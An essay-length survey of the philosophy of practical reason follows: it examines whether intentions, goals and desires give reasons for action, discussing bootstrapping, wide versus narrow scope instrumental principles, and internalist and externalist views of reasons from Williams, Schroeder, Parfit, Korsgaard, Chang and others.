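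Piller agrees that you should change your mind about Paris, but he thinks this is because your intention was irrational, not because intentions are never reasons. A man's belief that he is the King of France does not support his belief that France is still a monarchy, but we don't conclude that beliefs never support other beliefs. Similarly, we can say that irrational intentions give no reasons and leave open whether rational ones do. Bratman (1981) had gone further than Piller does, accepting that even an irrational intention can tip the balance of reasons. Smith (2016) also wants philosophers to stop treating the bootstrapping objection as a central insight, so that they can properly investigate whether intentions give reasons.

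Piller's reply works well against the Paris case and Bratman's case, both of which involve a mistake. It is weaker against White's argument, which is about the place of decisions in deliberation and applies to sensible goals as much as to silly ones. Piller also concedes that an intention nobody should have formed gives no reason to carry it out.

### Where reasons for the means come from

We plainly do have reasons to take the means to some ends. If I ought to see that my child gets a decent education, then I ought to enrol her in school. White points out that this remains true even if I have no intention of educating her. Any reason to educate her is also a reason to enrol her, and philosophers say that such reasons *transmit* from the end to the means. If there is no reason to pursue the end, no reason transmits to the means. In another of White's examples, Carla is determined to destroy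 the reputation of Ralph, who is innocent, and her determination gives her no reason to spread rumours about him.

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Joseph Raz took it for granted that having an end gives you no reason to pursue it. Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005), thought this so obvious that Raz did not need to argue for it. In *Instrumental Rationality*, a later reply to critics, Raz added that having *worthwhile* ends can still affect what reasons we have. According to his Facilitative Principle, when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to follow any one of the plans open to us that would help us do it, but only one.

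Such principles are hard to get exactly right. A simple one, which Kolodny and Brunero call Ought Necessity, is that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever is necessary for it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate ought to review a certain book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. If he therefore ought to decline, Ought Necessity is false. Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that Procrastinate would then be in a position where he ought to accept and write the review and also ought to decline, and he cannot do both.

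Another difficulty arises when the only means to a goal is terrible. Suppose you have reason to improve your college's policy, but changes need unanimous approval and an old don opposes every one, so you could improve the policy only by killing him. Some philosophers deny that you have any reason to kill him. Others say you do have one, but the reasons against are so much stronger that nobody would bother to mention it. Ought Necessity avoids this dispute because the need for murder is a strong reason not to improve the policy, so it isn't true that you ought to improve it.

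Reasoning about means can therefore count against an end. Brunero's *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency* (2005) gives a milder example, in which a man cannot buy a boat without borrowing money and sees no reason to borrow. If he reasons correctly, he will conclude that he has no reason to buy the boat.

### The ruler and his rival

Even if a goal gives us no reason to pursue it, something has gone wrong with a person who has a goal and won't take the steps she thinks necessary. Jonathan Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, imagines that you are at a fair, intend to ride the rollercoaster and believe that you must stand in line to ride it, yet do not intend to stand in line. You are being irrational, even if you ought not to be at the fair at all. The requirement you are violating is the instrumental principle. Philosophers state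 it in two ways, which differ in how much of the sentence the word "ought" governs:

- *Narrow scope:* If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then you ought to intend M.
- *Wide scope:* You ought to be such that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

Both versions need qualifications, which Kolodny and Brunero illustrate. The belief has to be about necessary means, since someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly may be planning to go by sea. You must also believe that you have to *intend* the means. A dentist may know that she can't pull your tooth without hurting you, but she can pull it without intending to hurt you. Finally, you must believe that you have to intend the means now. A new doctoral student doesn't yet need to intend to submit the final paperwork.

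Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He meets the narrow principle's condition, so the principle implies that he ought to intend to kill his rival. This is a worse case of bootstrapping than before, because his intention has produced an "ought" and not just a reason. That can't be right, because, as Way observes in the encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality*, you ought not to take wicked or crazy means to your ends.

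In the wide-scope version, "ought" governs the whole conditional. The ruler ought to avoid the combination of intending to stay in power, believing that this requires him to intend the killing, and not intending it. He can do so by forming the intention to kill, giving up his intention to stay in power, or revising his belief. The principle doesn't favour any of these over the others, so we can't conclude that he ought to intend the killing.

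Let *p* mean that the ruler intends to stay in power and has his belief about what this requires, let *q* mean that he intends the killing, and let O mean "it ought to be that".

| | Principle | Given that *p* is true |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | *p* → O(*q*) | O(*q*) follows |
| Wide scope | O(*p* → *q*) | O(*q*) does not follow |

On the usual assumptions about "ought", O(*q*) follows from the wide-scope principle together with O(*p*), the claim that the ruler ought to have his intention and his belief. So the principle supports the means only when one already ought to intend the end. If staying in power requires a murder, that is an excellent reason to deny that the ruler ought to intend to stay in power.

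The bootstrapping argument also applies to a weaker version of the narrow principle, on which the ruler merely has *a reason* to intend the killing. Way adds that the weaker principle doesn't explain what is wrong with being incoherent. We are always failing to do things we have some reason to do, and often there is nothing wrong with that, whereas there is definitely something wrong with your attitudes at the fair.

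Critics object that the wide-scope principle treats all ways of becoming coherent alike. Kolodny and Brunero set out this symmetry objection in *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplement to their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article. Suppose the ruler persuades himself, against all his evidence, that his rival is harmless. He would satisfy the principle, but this seems less rational than taking the means or abandoning the end. Abandoning an end can also look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it, as someone who resigns from a club escapes its dues without paying them.

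Defenders of wide scope can answer the first complaint by saying that the ruler's new belief violates a separate requirement to believe what the evidence supports. The comparison with club dues is harder to answer. But it concerns what *rationality* requires, and doesn't make it more plausible that the ruler ought to intend the killing. A philosopher who accepts narrow scope because of the comparison can say that rationality requires the ruler to intend the killing, but deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires.

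### Ends the ruler cannot give up

Under the wide-scope principle, the ruler has no duty to intend the killing, because he has other ways to comply. But suppose he can neither give up his intention to stay in power nor revise his belief. Then he can be coherent only by intending the killing. If he ought to be coherent, then by Ought Necessity he ought to intend to kill his rival. Kieran Setiya made this objection in 2007, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan.

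One reply is to reject Ought Necessity, which the Professor Procrastinate example had already put in doubt. But Broome, a leading defender of wide scope, accepts a rule that seems to cause the same problem. Piller quotes him as holding that if *p* is necessary, and you are under an obligation that if *p* then *q*, you are under an obligation that *q*. Broome uses the rule to explain promises. Morality always requires that if you have promised to do something, you do it. Once you have promised, you can't change the past, so morality requires you to do what you promised. A ruler who can't change his intention or his belief seems to be in the same position. If so, rationality requires him to intend the killing, and Broome can avoid concluding that the ruler *ought* to intend it only by doubting that we ought to do what rationality requires.

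Raz's work suggests a similar problem even for a ruler who can change his mind. Raz argues that people have reason to do whatever will make them conform to the reasons that apply to them. So if you have a reason to bring about either P or Q, you have a reason to bring about P and a reason to bring about Q. If the ruler has a reason to be coherent, he therefore has a reason to intend the killing, since that is one way of being coherent.

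Broome offers a counterexample to Raz's principle. A hungry man can stop his hunger pangs by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, so the principle implies that he has a reason to kill himself. Raz accepts this, and explains that it sounds odd only because the reasons against suicide are so much stronger. But the same explanation applies to the ruler, who would have a very weak reason to intend a murder and much stronger reasons against it. Raz's argument is therefore no objection to the idea that there is a reason to be coherent.

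Ryan Millsap's work gives a better argument against the principle, at least without restrictions. Suppose you have a reason to visit your mother. To visit her, it is necessary to do at least one of two things, visit her or burn down the library. Burning down the library is sufficient for doing at least one of them. If reasons always transmit to both necessary and sufficient means, you have a reason to burn down the library. The same argument would show that if you have a reason to do one thing, you have a reason to do everything.

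### Whether there is reason to be coherent

All these arguments about the ruler assume that he ought to be coherent, or at least has some reason to be. Kolodny doubts this and asks what the reason could be. Way reviews the answers Kolodny considers, one of which is that coherence helps us achieve other things we ought to achieve. But the ruler could become coherent by intending to kill his rival, without achieving anything he ought to. A *disposition* to be coherent might serve people well over the long run, but a reason to have a disposition isn't a reason to exercise it on every occasion.

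Another answer is that nobody could have intentions without being coherent. That seems false, since people are sometimes incoherent. At most, having intentions requires a disposition to be coherent, which again gives no reason to be coherent in each case. Kolodny also denies that coherence is worth having for its own sake, and thinks it outlandish to put "psychic tidiness" alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

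Kolodny holds that the pressure we feel to be coherent comes from our beliefs about our reasons. When we tell someone she is being irrational, we are pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do, and she may be mistaken about that. This account has trouble with the case of a woman who knows she ought to abandon her plan to kill her boss, but instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. She defies her own judgement about her reasons, yet she seems to satisfy some requirement that she would have violated by keeping the plan and doing nothing about it.

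Broome (2007) was also sceptical, finding no satisfactory argument that rationality's requiring you to do something is a reason to do it. *Vindicating the normativity of rationality* presents the demand for such an argument as a mistake, like the one H. A. Prichard found in the demand for a reason to be moral. On this view, failing to find an independent reason to be rational does not weaken our grounds for thinking that we ought to be.

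In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman later tried to supply the reason Kolodny asks for. He holds that we have a reason to govern our own lives, and that being coherent is part of doing so. So we normally have a reason to be coherent in each particular case, not just a reason to be generally disposed that way. If he is right, adopting a goal does affect our reasons, because we can then govern ourselves only by taking the means we believe necessary or by changing our minds about the goal or the means.

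This also gives Bratman an answer to the problem of ends that an agent can't give up. A ruler who can't revise his end can't govern himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there, and no reason transmits to the killing. As Kolodny and Brunero point out, Bratman must then allow that the ruler can be irrational without having any reason not to be.

Brunero raised a further difficulty in 2010. Suppose the ruler doesn't know that he cannot give up his end, reflects carefully, and decides to intend the killing. That looks like self-governance, so on Bratman's view he does have a reason to be coherent, and that reason transmits to the killing after all. The objection works only if reasons transmit in this way. A ruler who can give up power can govern himself just as well by stepping down as by killing his rival.

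### Choosing among permissible goals

Goals seem to matter more when there are several good ones to choose from. White imagines that he has a free afternoon and could either visit his friend Gilly, who lives across the river to the north, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are good ways to spend the time, but he can't do both. He has sufficient reason to visit Gilly, and he must cross the river to do it. If reasons always transmit from worthwhile ends to necessary means, he has a reason to cross the river even if he has decided on the exhibition. But crossing would then be a waste of time. It seems he can't tell whether he has any reason to cross until he knows which goal he has adopted.

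Kolodny and Brunero deal with such cases by treating an intention as evidence of what the agent will do. On Kolodny's principle, if there is reason to achieve an end, there is reason to take any step that has some probability of helping, and the strength of that reason depends on both the probability and the reason for the end. White can expect to keep going after he crosses the river if he intends to visit Gilly, but not if he intends to see the exhibition. Intending to visit Gilly makes crossing more likely to do some good, though the intention isn't itself a reason to cross.

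White objects that this allows bootstrapping again. Suppose two goals each take three steps, you can't achieve both, and you have much stronger reasons to pursue one of them, but you choose the other. You can predict that you will complete the three steps toward the goal you chose and not the steps toward the better one. So you have a reason to take the first step toward the worse goal and none to take the first step toward the better one, only because you chose badly.

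White's solution is that the reason favours crossing the river for the sake of visiting Gilly, not crossing it for just any purpose. This reason comes from the value of the visit, so the decision to visit neither creates nor strengthens it. The reason doesn't support crossing the river and then turning back to look at the paintings. On this view, the woman who could have taken up either the oboe or the cello also had a reason all along to buy reeds in order to play the oboe. Choosing the oboe means that buying them is no longer pointless.

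Some philosophers think that choosing between equally good options creates a reason to stick with the choice. In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero attributes this "tie-breaker" view to T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang. He attributes to Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard the broader view that intending any end gives a reason to take the means to it, and he rejects both views.

Piller offers a case that seems to support tie-breakers. You can give a benefit to only one of two equally deserving people, so you toss a coin, with heads for the first person and tails for the second. You had no reason to assign heads to one rather than the other. Yet once the coin comes up heads, you have a very strong reason to give the benefit to the first person. It is doubtful that your intention alone gives you this reason, because fairness explains it just as well. The lottery would be unfair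 if you could reverse the assignment after seeing the result.

A choice with nothing else at stake is a better test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you ought to take one of two equally good cans of beans. Suppose you decide on the left one and then, with no extra trouble, take the right one instead. It is hard to find any reason you have gone against.

The weak thesis, that serving a goal never suffices for overall justification, still holds, because even if intentions are reasons, other reasons can outweigh them. The middle thesis is also well supported for goals that we adopt by deciding. White's tile example supports its more demanding form, which requires the goal to be worthwhile, because rotating the tiles is permissible but pointless. Piller, who defends intentions as reasons, excludes silly and irrational ones. The main objection to the middle thesis is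 that if the ruler had a reason to be coherent and Raz's principle were true, he would have a faint reason to intend a murder.

The strong thesis says that whatever favours an act favours it equally for someone without the goal. This can be true only if we include the goal in the description of the act, as White does. The thesis is false of simply crossing the river, which is pointless for someone on his way to the exhibition, but it can still be true of crossing the river in order to see Gilly. The bootstrapping argument does not support the middle or the strong thesis when a goal comes from a desire that the agent never chose to have.

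## Views on which desires and goals do give reasons

The bootstrapping argument leaves open whether our desires give us reasons, because we never decided to want most of what we want. Mark Schroeder (2010) gives an example in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, a summary of his 2007 book. Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley can't stand it. Both are invited to a party tonight. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. As far as we know, they differ in no other way, so their reasons seem to differ because they like different things.

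*Internalism* about reasons is the view that all normative reasons depend in some way on motivation, either on what actually moves the agent or on what would move her under certain conditions. *Externalism* is the view that some reasons don't. Stephen Finlay and Schroeder distinguish many versions of internalism in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey. The best known is the Humean theory of reasons, according to which there is a reason for someone to do something only if doing it would serve a desire she has, and that desire is the source of the reason. Scholars disagree about whether Hume believed this.

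### Williams on gin and petrol

Bernard Williams made the classic case for internalism in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He starts from the simplest model, in which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing so would serve one of her desires, and then corrects it.

Williams holds that a desire gives no reason for an act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. For example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though doing so would be rational relative to his mistake. If he does drink it, we can explain this by his reasons, just as we could if it had been gin. Williams denies that this shows he had a reason to drink it, because if it did, internal reasons would concern only explanation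 and not the man's rationality.

Williams also understands motivation and deliberation broadly. A person's *subjective motivational set*, as he calls it, includes her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things, as well as her desires, and none of these need be selfish. Deliberation includes finding means to ends, but also working out how to fit two things she wants into one day, which of them matters more to her, or what would make for an entertaining evening. She might also imagine an outcome so vividly that she stops wanting it. According to Williams, she has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation of this kind, starting from her existing motivations, could motivate her to do it.

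Williams concludes that someone who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he really doesn't care about his health and neither correcting his beliefs nor any amount of deliberation would change that. These conditions are hard to meet. When someone who refuses the medicine says he doesn't care, we usually suspect that at some level he must want to be well.

His main example of an alleged external reason is from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose his family insist that there is a reason for him to enlist, and would go on insisting even if they knew that nothing in his motivations could lead him to it. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

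1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain his enlisting.
2. Nothing can explain an intentional action except something that motivates the agent. An external reason is supposed to hold whatever motivates Owen, so by itself it can't explain anything he does.
3. If Owen came to *believe* that family honour was a reason to enlist, his belief could explain his enlisting. But for the belief to be true, it would have to be the case that correct deliberation would motivate him to enlist, whatever motivations he started with.
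4. That can't be the case, because he would have no motivation to deliberate from. If he had one, the reason would be internal.

We can still tell people like Owen that they are selfish, cruel or imprudent, or that things would be nicer if they were different. Williams objects only to adding that they are being irrational, which he calls "bluff".

Many philosophers understand Williams to argue that reasons require desires because reasons must be able to motivate, and only someone with a suitable desire can be motivated. Finlay and Schroeder point out that this argument relies on two senses of "able". The claim that a reason must be able to motivate a person is plausible if it means only that the reason would motivate her if she were fully rational, or perhaps virtuous. But she might fail to be rational or virtuous because she lacks certain desires. The conclusion follows only if a reason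 must be able to motivate her given her actual psychology, which no externalist will grant.

In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009), Finlay argues that this common reading is mistaken. He takes Williams to define a reason as something that would explain the agent's motivation if she deliberated soundly and without error or ignorance. The family's military tradition is then a reason for Owen only if the tradition itself, and not merely his belief that it is a reason, would explain his motivation to enlist. This reading fits the text better, since Williams agrees that beliefs about external reasons can motivate people. But an externalist can deny that a reason explains what someone would do, and say instead that it explains why doing it would be good.

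### The charge of confusion

Later philosophers have repeated Frankena's complaint that internalists confuse motivating reasons with justifying ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lenman reports that E. J. Bond made the same complaint about Williams in *Reason and Value* (1983). Derek Parfit later extended it to Christine Korsgaard, Thomas Nagel, J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and several others.

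Their obvious target is Williams's premise that a reason must be able to explain an action. Lenman considers two readings. If the premise means that every justifying reason sometimes explains what somebody does, it is false. Suppose that some easily made compound would cure all cancers but nobody ever discovers this. There is an excellent reason to make the compound, though nobody will ever make it for that reason. If the premise means only that a justifying reason *might* explain what somebody does, it is plausible but vague, because it leaves open how far we may imagine the person differing from her actual self. With no limit on that difference, the premise is trivial. Williams tries to set the limit at what she could reach by sound deliberation from her existing motivations.

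None of this shows that Williams missed the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. The man who mistakes petrol for gin has a motivating reason to drink it but no normative one, and Williams revises his theory to get that result. Lenman replies on his behalf that internalists like Williams understand the distinction but doubt that we would know what we were talking about if justifying reasons had as little to do with motivation as externalists suppose. T. M. Scanlon, an externalist, says that a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something, and that if we ask how it counts in favour, we can only answer that it provides a reason. Williams would find this mysterious, but Scanlon thinks some concept has to be basic and this one is clear enough.

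Externalists also compare reasons for action with reasons for belief. If a husband has strong evidence that his wife is having an affair, he has a reason to believe it, however much he would prefer not to. Externalists ask why all his reasons for action should depend on his desires when this reason for belief doesn't. Internalists can reply that belief by its nature aims at truth while action aims at satisfying some desire, but externalists will dispute this claim about action. Distinguishing normative reasons from motivating ones doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a normative reason is.

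### Schroeder on dancing and weight

Schroeder's theory, which he calls Hypotheticalism, is the most developed version of the Humean theory. McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, quotes its central definition, which amounts to this:

A fact is a reason for someone to act in a certain way if and only if that person desires some state of affairs and the fact helps explain how acting that way would promote it.

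In Ronnie's case, R is that there will be dancing at the party, A is going there, and p might be that he dances. The fact about the party is his reason, and his desire is only a background condition that makes it one. So the theory doesn't require Ronnie to think about his own psychology when he decides whether to go. Schroeder also denies that Ronnie's reason derives from a more basic reason to do what one wants. He holds that having a reason just consists in having this kind of psychology in these circumstances.

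Because R has to be true, a mistake about the means can't give a normative reason on this theory either. If the band has cancelled and there will be no dancing, Ronnie may have a subjective reason to go, but the facts don't favour his going.

Critics object that the theory generates too many reasons. Schroeder himself gives an example in his book. Your car contains your recommended daily intake of iron, so if you want to get enough iron, you seem to have a reason to eat your car. Schroeder accepts that you do have this reason. He argues that when a reason has almost no weight, we wrongly judge that there is no reason at all, so our intuitions about such cases are not good evidence against the theory.

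This reply needs an account of what determines a reason's weight. Schroeder rejects Proportionalism, the view that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it and to how well the action promotes that desire. If Proportionalism were true and sticking pins in flags really killed people, Galahad would have more reason to use the pins the more intensely he hated Paraguayans.

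Schroeder argues in his *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (2010) that a reason's weight is the weight it is *correct* to place on it in deliberation. The correct weight depends on reasons of the right kind for placing more or less weight on it, which are those that everyone who deliberates necessarily shares. An offer of money to treat the iron in your car as a weighty consideration would be a reason of the wrong kind. Galahad's reason could then be very slight even if his hatred were extreme, because everyone who deliberates, including Galahad, would have reason to give it hardly any weight.

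The account therefore requires some reasons that everybody shares, and a Humean theory makes these hard to find. In Schroeder's example, Katie's need for help seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they want. Yet some people might have no desire that helping her would serve. If they have no reason to help, then presumably some people who have no desire to avoid murder have no reason to avoid it. Schroeder notes three well-known responses. Mackie concluded that nothing is really wrong, Gilbert Harman that wrongness is relative to people who have the relevant reasons, and Philippa Foot that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason not to do it.

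Schroeder hoped to avoid all three by making it very easy for an action to promote a desire. Helping Katie would then promote some desire of every possible agent, though not the same desire in each case. McPherson replies that this threatens an "explosion" of reasons. Suppose you want to get home on time. Scratching your ear, or trying to drive your car off a cliff, could conceivably lead to your getting home on time. If any chance is enough for an action to promote a desire, you have a reason to do each. McPherson also suspects that if the notion of promotion is loose enough for Katie's need to explain why helping her serves everyone's desires, it is loose enough for her need to explain why *harming* her does too.

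An explosion would also ruin the account of weight. If everyone shared reasons for giving every possible weight to every consideration, no reason would be weightier than any other, and Schroeder could no longer dismiss the reason to eat your car as negligible. He calls this the fundamental tension in his project and writes, "I honestly don't know if this tightrope walk can be carried off". He also weakens his claim. Children and some animals seem to act for reasons without having moral reasons, so perhaps only moral agents need to share these. Moral agents might be those with some desire, such as to be loved or not to be despised, that living up to other people's legitimate expectations would fulfil. This is more plausible than the original claim, but someone with no such desire would have no moral reasons.

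One can also doubt that Ronnie's *desire* explains his reason. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, mention Scanlon's doubts about such cases. An alternative explanation is that Ronnie will enjoy the party and Bradley won't. We usually want what we enjoy, so these explanations are hard to tell apart. To separate them, we would need someone who would enjoy dancing but has no desire that dancing would serve, not even a desire for pleasure. Finlay and Schroeder think such people are rare and peculiar, and report that philosophers' intuitions about them differ radically.

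### Finlay on "good"

Finlay's theory combines features of desire-based and value-based theories. In *Explaining Reasons*, he argues that the word "reason" always means an explanation why. For example, the reason a bridge fell explains why it fell. On this view, a normative reason for an action explains why the action would be good. Finlay (2020), in *A "Good" Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons*, specifies that the action need only be good in some way and to some degree.

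Finlay thinks that things are good only relative to some end, so his theory is not a value-based one, though it may sound like one. Roughly, to call something good is to say that it makes a certain end more likely. An umbrella is good for staying dry, and arsenic is good for killing both rats and people. We can criticize an end as bad, but only relative to some other end.

The end needn't be one the agent has. Suppose we say that the pain an act would cause is a reason for a sadist not to do it. Finlay holds that this can be true, because we are speaking relative to our own concern for the victim. The sadist can ignore this reason without being irrational, since he doesn't share the concern. Likewise, Owen's family could truly say there is a reason for him to enlist, relative to the end of upholding a military tradition.

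But Owen could also truly say that, relative to his own ends, there is no such reason. He and his family would then both be right, even though they seem to disagree. Finlay can say that they disagree about which ends to pursue. Externalists will answer that the family meant to say what Owen should do, not just what would serve an end he doesn't have.

### Radios, agony and future Tuesdays

Warren Quinn tried to show that a disposition to pursue something gives no reason to pursue it. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), he imagines a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man has no further aim, such as hearing music or news or avoiding silence. Quinn thinks this disposition doesn't give him even a weak reason to turn the radios on. Parfit similarly objected that desire-based theories seem to imply that a person with strange enough motivations would have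 reason to eat light bulbs.

These cases are compatible with internalism. Finlay and Schroeder stress that internalism gives only a necessary condition for having a reason, so an internalist can agree that some desires give no reasons. But the cases do weaken the argument for the Humean theory, which moves from Ronnie's reason to a simple explanation of all reasons, that they come from desires. If some desires give no reasons, we need to know what Ronnie's desire has that the disposition to turn on radios lacks. The answer might be that dancing is worthwhile or enjoyable, and then the worth or enjoyment may be the real source of his reason.

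Schroeder could say that Quinn's man has a reason too slight for anyone to mention. He could also deny that the man has a desire. According to McPherson, Schroeder thinks that when a person desires something, her attention is drawn to considerations that would help bring it about, and these strike her as reasons. If nothing about silent radios strikes the man as a reason to turn them on, on this account he has only an odd reflex. But we can change the example so that a radio's being off does strike him as a reason, though he can't say what would be good about turning it on. Philosophers who share Quinn's intuition will probably say that he still has no reason to turn it on.

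Parfit uses his best-known examples to attack the necessary condition. *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday and that he will mind it when it comes. It seems clear that he has a reason to choose the mild pain. But if his present desires determine his reasons, and he isn't making a factual mistake, it is hard to see where that reason would come from.

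In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit generalizes the argument. Suppose someone knows she will be in agony. Even after ideal deliberation, she has no desire to avoid it, and it would not interfere with anything else she wants. Theories that base all reasons on what a person wants after such deliberation imply that she has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thinks we all have a reason to avoid future agony, so he concludes that these theories are false.

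One reply is to count the desires that people will have later. When Tuesday comes, the man will badly want the pain to stop, and that could give him a reason now. Nagel's work suggests a less bizarre example. Someone who is going to Israel in six months doesn't care today that she knows no Hebrew, but she will regret it when she is there. If her future desires count, she has a reason to study now. But Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this compromise may be unstable, because if a desire I don't have yet can give me a reason, it is unclear why somebody else's desire can't. Williams could not count future desires without giving up his view that reasons depend on the agent's existing motivations.

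Another reply, which Sharon Street gives in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), is to accept what Parfit finds incredible. She argues that anyone who was truly and coherently indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays would be so unlike us that we shouldn't trust our first reactions to him. This seems right about Tuesdays, because we can hardly imagine such a person. It is less convincing about agony in general, because we can imagine someone who has stopped caring what happens to her, perhaps out of despair. Most of us would still think she had a reason to avoid agony.

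### Willing an end and committing to it

Korsgaard accepts a form of internalism, on which reasons must be able to motivate us so far as we are rational. But in 1986 she pointed out that this puts no limit on reasons until we know what being rational involves. If some principles would move every rational person, the reasons based on them apply to everyone. Michael Smith similarly hopes that fully informed people who resolved all the conflicts among their desires would end up wanting the same things. Richard Joyce replies that their final desires would depend on the ones they started with.

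In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard criticized as unstable the view that reason can guide only our choice of means. Suppose that a person's end is just whatever she wants most at the moment. Someone who intends to have a tooth out, then sees the drill and runs, would merely have changed her end from healthy teeth to escape. Nobody could ever fail to take the means to her ends, so the instrumental principle, that we ought to take those means, would rule nothing out and would not be a norm. Willing an end must therefore involve committing oneself to pursue it even when other desires get in the way, and Korsgaard thinks that a person can do this only if she treats the end as worth pursuing. If so, nobody can accept the instrumental principle as a norm while rejecting all norms about ends.

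This is a good argument against stopping at instrumental reason, but treating an end as worth pursuing doesn't make it worth pursuing. Galahad is quite sure that destroying the Paraguayans is worthwhile. To exclude his end, Korsgaard relies on a more ambitious claim, that willing anything at all commits us to principles that include the moral law. David Enoch objects that someone could ask why she should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense if she could be something very similar without those commitments.

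Ruth Chang, in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), gives the will a smaller but more creative role. Some of our reasons are *given* to us by the facts, and we can't change them by choosing. But given reasons don't always settle a choice. For the woman who could take up either the oboe or the cello, it may be that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either, since a small discount on the oboe wouldn't make it the right choice. Chang describes such options as *on a par*. She holds that the woman can then give herself a new reason to play the oboe by committing herself to it.

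Chang avoids the worst forms of bootstrapping by holding that commitments create reasons only when given reasons run out. Galahad can't create a reason that competes with his victims' lives, and nobody can make a trip to Paris worthwhile by deciding to go when the given reasons are against it. Chang can also agree that a shopper who picks one of two identical cans of beans gains no reason to keep it, because picking a can isn't committing to it.

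It is harder to say whether the commitment itself gives the oboist a reason. After a year she has an instrument, some skill and perhaps friends in an orchestra, and these are ordinary given reasons to continue. To test the commitment alone, we have to imagine that she commits on Monday and could switch to the cello on Tuesday without losing anything. Chang would say that she now has more reason to stay with the oboe. But if she can withdraw her commitment at will, it is hard to see how the commitment could be a reason not to withdraw it. Comparing intentions to promises raised the same difficulty.

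### What the views leave in dispute

None of these philosophers thinks that serving a goal is enough to justify an act overall. Williams says that a person can have reason to do many things that he has stronger reasons not to do. The maximizing conception of rationality comes closest to denying the weak thesis. It holds that a person should do whatever best advances all her ends taken together, so a murderer whose other ends don't conflict with the murder may be perfectly rational. To conclude that the murder was permissible, however, we would also have to assume that morality can't require anything the murderer lacks reason to do, and Foot, for one, rejected that assumption.

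The strong thesis, that having a goal adds no reason at all, is more doubtful than it was when we considered only decisions, but Ronnie's case doesn't refute it. Liking to dance is not the same as having dancing as a goal, and a defender of the thesis can say that the prospect of enjoyment gives Ronnie a reason to go whether or not he has made it his goal. Chang's oboist example challenges the thesis more directly, since the oboist differs from her uncommitted self only in what she has committed herself to. The strength of this challenge depends on whether we share Chang's judgement about what happens on Tuesday.

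The sharpest disagreement is about the middle thesis, that a goal counts in favour of an act only if it is worthwhile or at least permissible. Quinn and Parfit accept a demanding form of this thesis, and Schroeder rejects it. Williams can remain neutral because he gives a necessary condition for having a reason, not a sufficient one. Finlay can accept the thesis only if we specify the end relative to which the goal is supposed to be worthwhile.

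Schroeder's appeal to negligible weight makes the disagreement hard to resolve by examples, but even a negligible reason should matter when no reason opposes it. Suppose that Quinn's man wants the radio on, that it is within reach, and that turning it on would have no drawbacks for him or anyone else. If he has even the slightest reason to turn it on, then he ought to, and leaving it off would be a small mistake. Many people will find it hard to believe that it would be a mistake at all.

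## How goals, means and norms are challenged

Unlike with Quinn's man and his radios, we can usually see the point of what people were after, and the argument is about what it was worth or what they did to get it. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) describes a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on the pavement, though he is careful not to hit other cars or lose control on the turns. He later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so reaching the hospital quickly mattered more than being polite to other people on the road or obeying traffic laws.

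In his account, the driver names his goal and also ranks saving a life above the norms he broke. If anything in the account justifies the drive, it is that ranking. A critic could reject the ranking, or accept it and argue that he had no need to drive like that.

### What can be wrong with a goal or a means

A goal may be worthless, like White's plan to rotate his bathroom tiles, or wrongful, like Galahad's plan to destroy a people. It may also be good but not this agent's to pursue. Punishing thieves is a proper goal for a court, but a shopkeeper who locks a thief in his cellar for six months can't defend himself by saying that a judge might have imposed the same sentence.

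A means may be ineffective, as Galahad's pins are. It may work but be unnecessary, because something less harmful would have worked as well. Even a necessary means may be disproportionate, if it does more harm than the goal is worth. Some means may be wrong whatever they achieve, as many people believe torture is. Someone who objects to torture on this ground would still object if the interrogator showed that its benefits outweighed the harm.

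A person who shares the agent's goal can still complain that his means were ineffective or needlessly harmful. But she can complain that they were disproportionate only if she cares about something besides the goal.

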